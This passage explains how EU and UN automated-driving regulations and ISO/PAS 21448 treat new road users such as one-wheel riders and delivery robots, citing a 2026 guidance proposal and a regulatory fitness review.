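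The clearest reference to new kinds of road user is in a proposed change to the regulation's guidance. In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed adding "dynamic element types" to a passage on safety cases that contained the words "no new behaviours or traffic flows" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The EU rules count traffic and vulnerable road users as dynamic elements, so a one-wheel rider could presumably be a new type. The change would draw attention to new machines as well as to new behaviour by familiar ones. But the guidance explains the regulation without adding obligations, and experts were still discussing a revised version in September (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

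Technical standards can supply some of the detail that the regulations leave out. The EU rules require assessors of a manufacturer's safety concept to know ISO/PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". The rules themselves cover hazards that arise without any fault, including missed detections. This matters for new kinds of road users because a detector that misses a one-wheel rider may be working exactly as its developers trained it.

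Delivery robots are vehicles as well as objects that other vehicles have to avoid, so they also raise the question of how the UN should categorize them. Experts who reviewed the existing vehicle regulations concluded that vehicle categories for delivery robots and urban shuttles may need to be considered in the future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).
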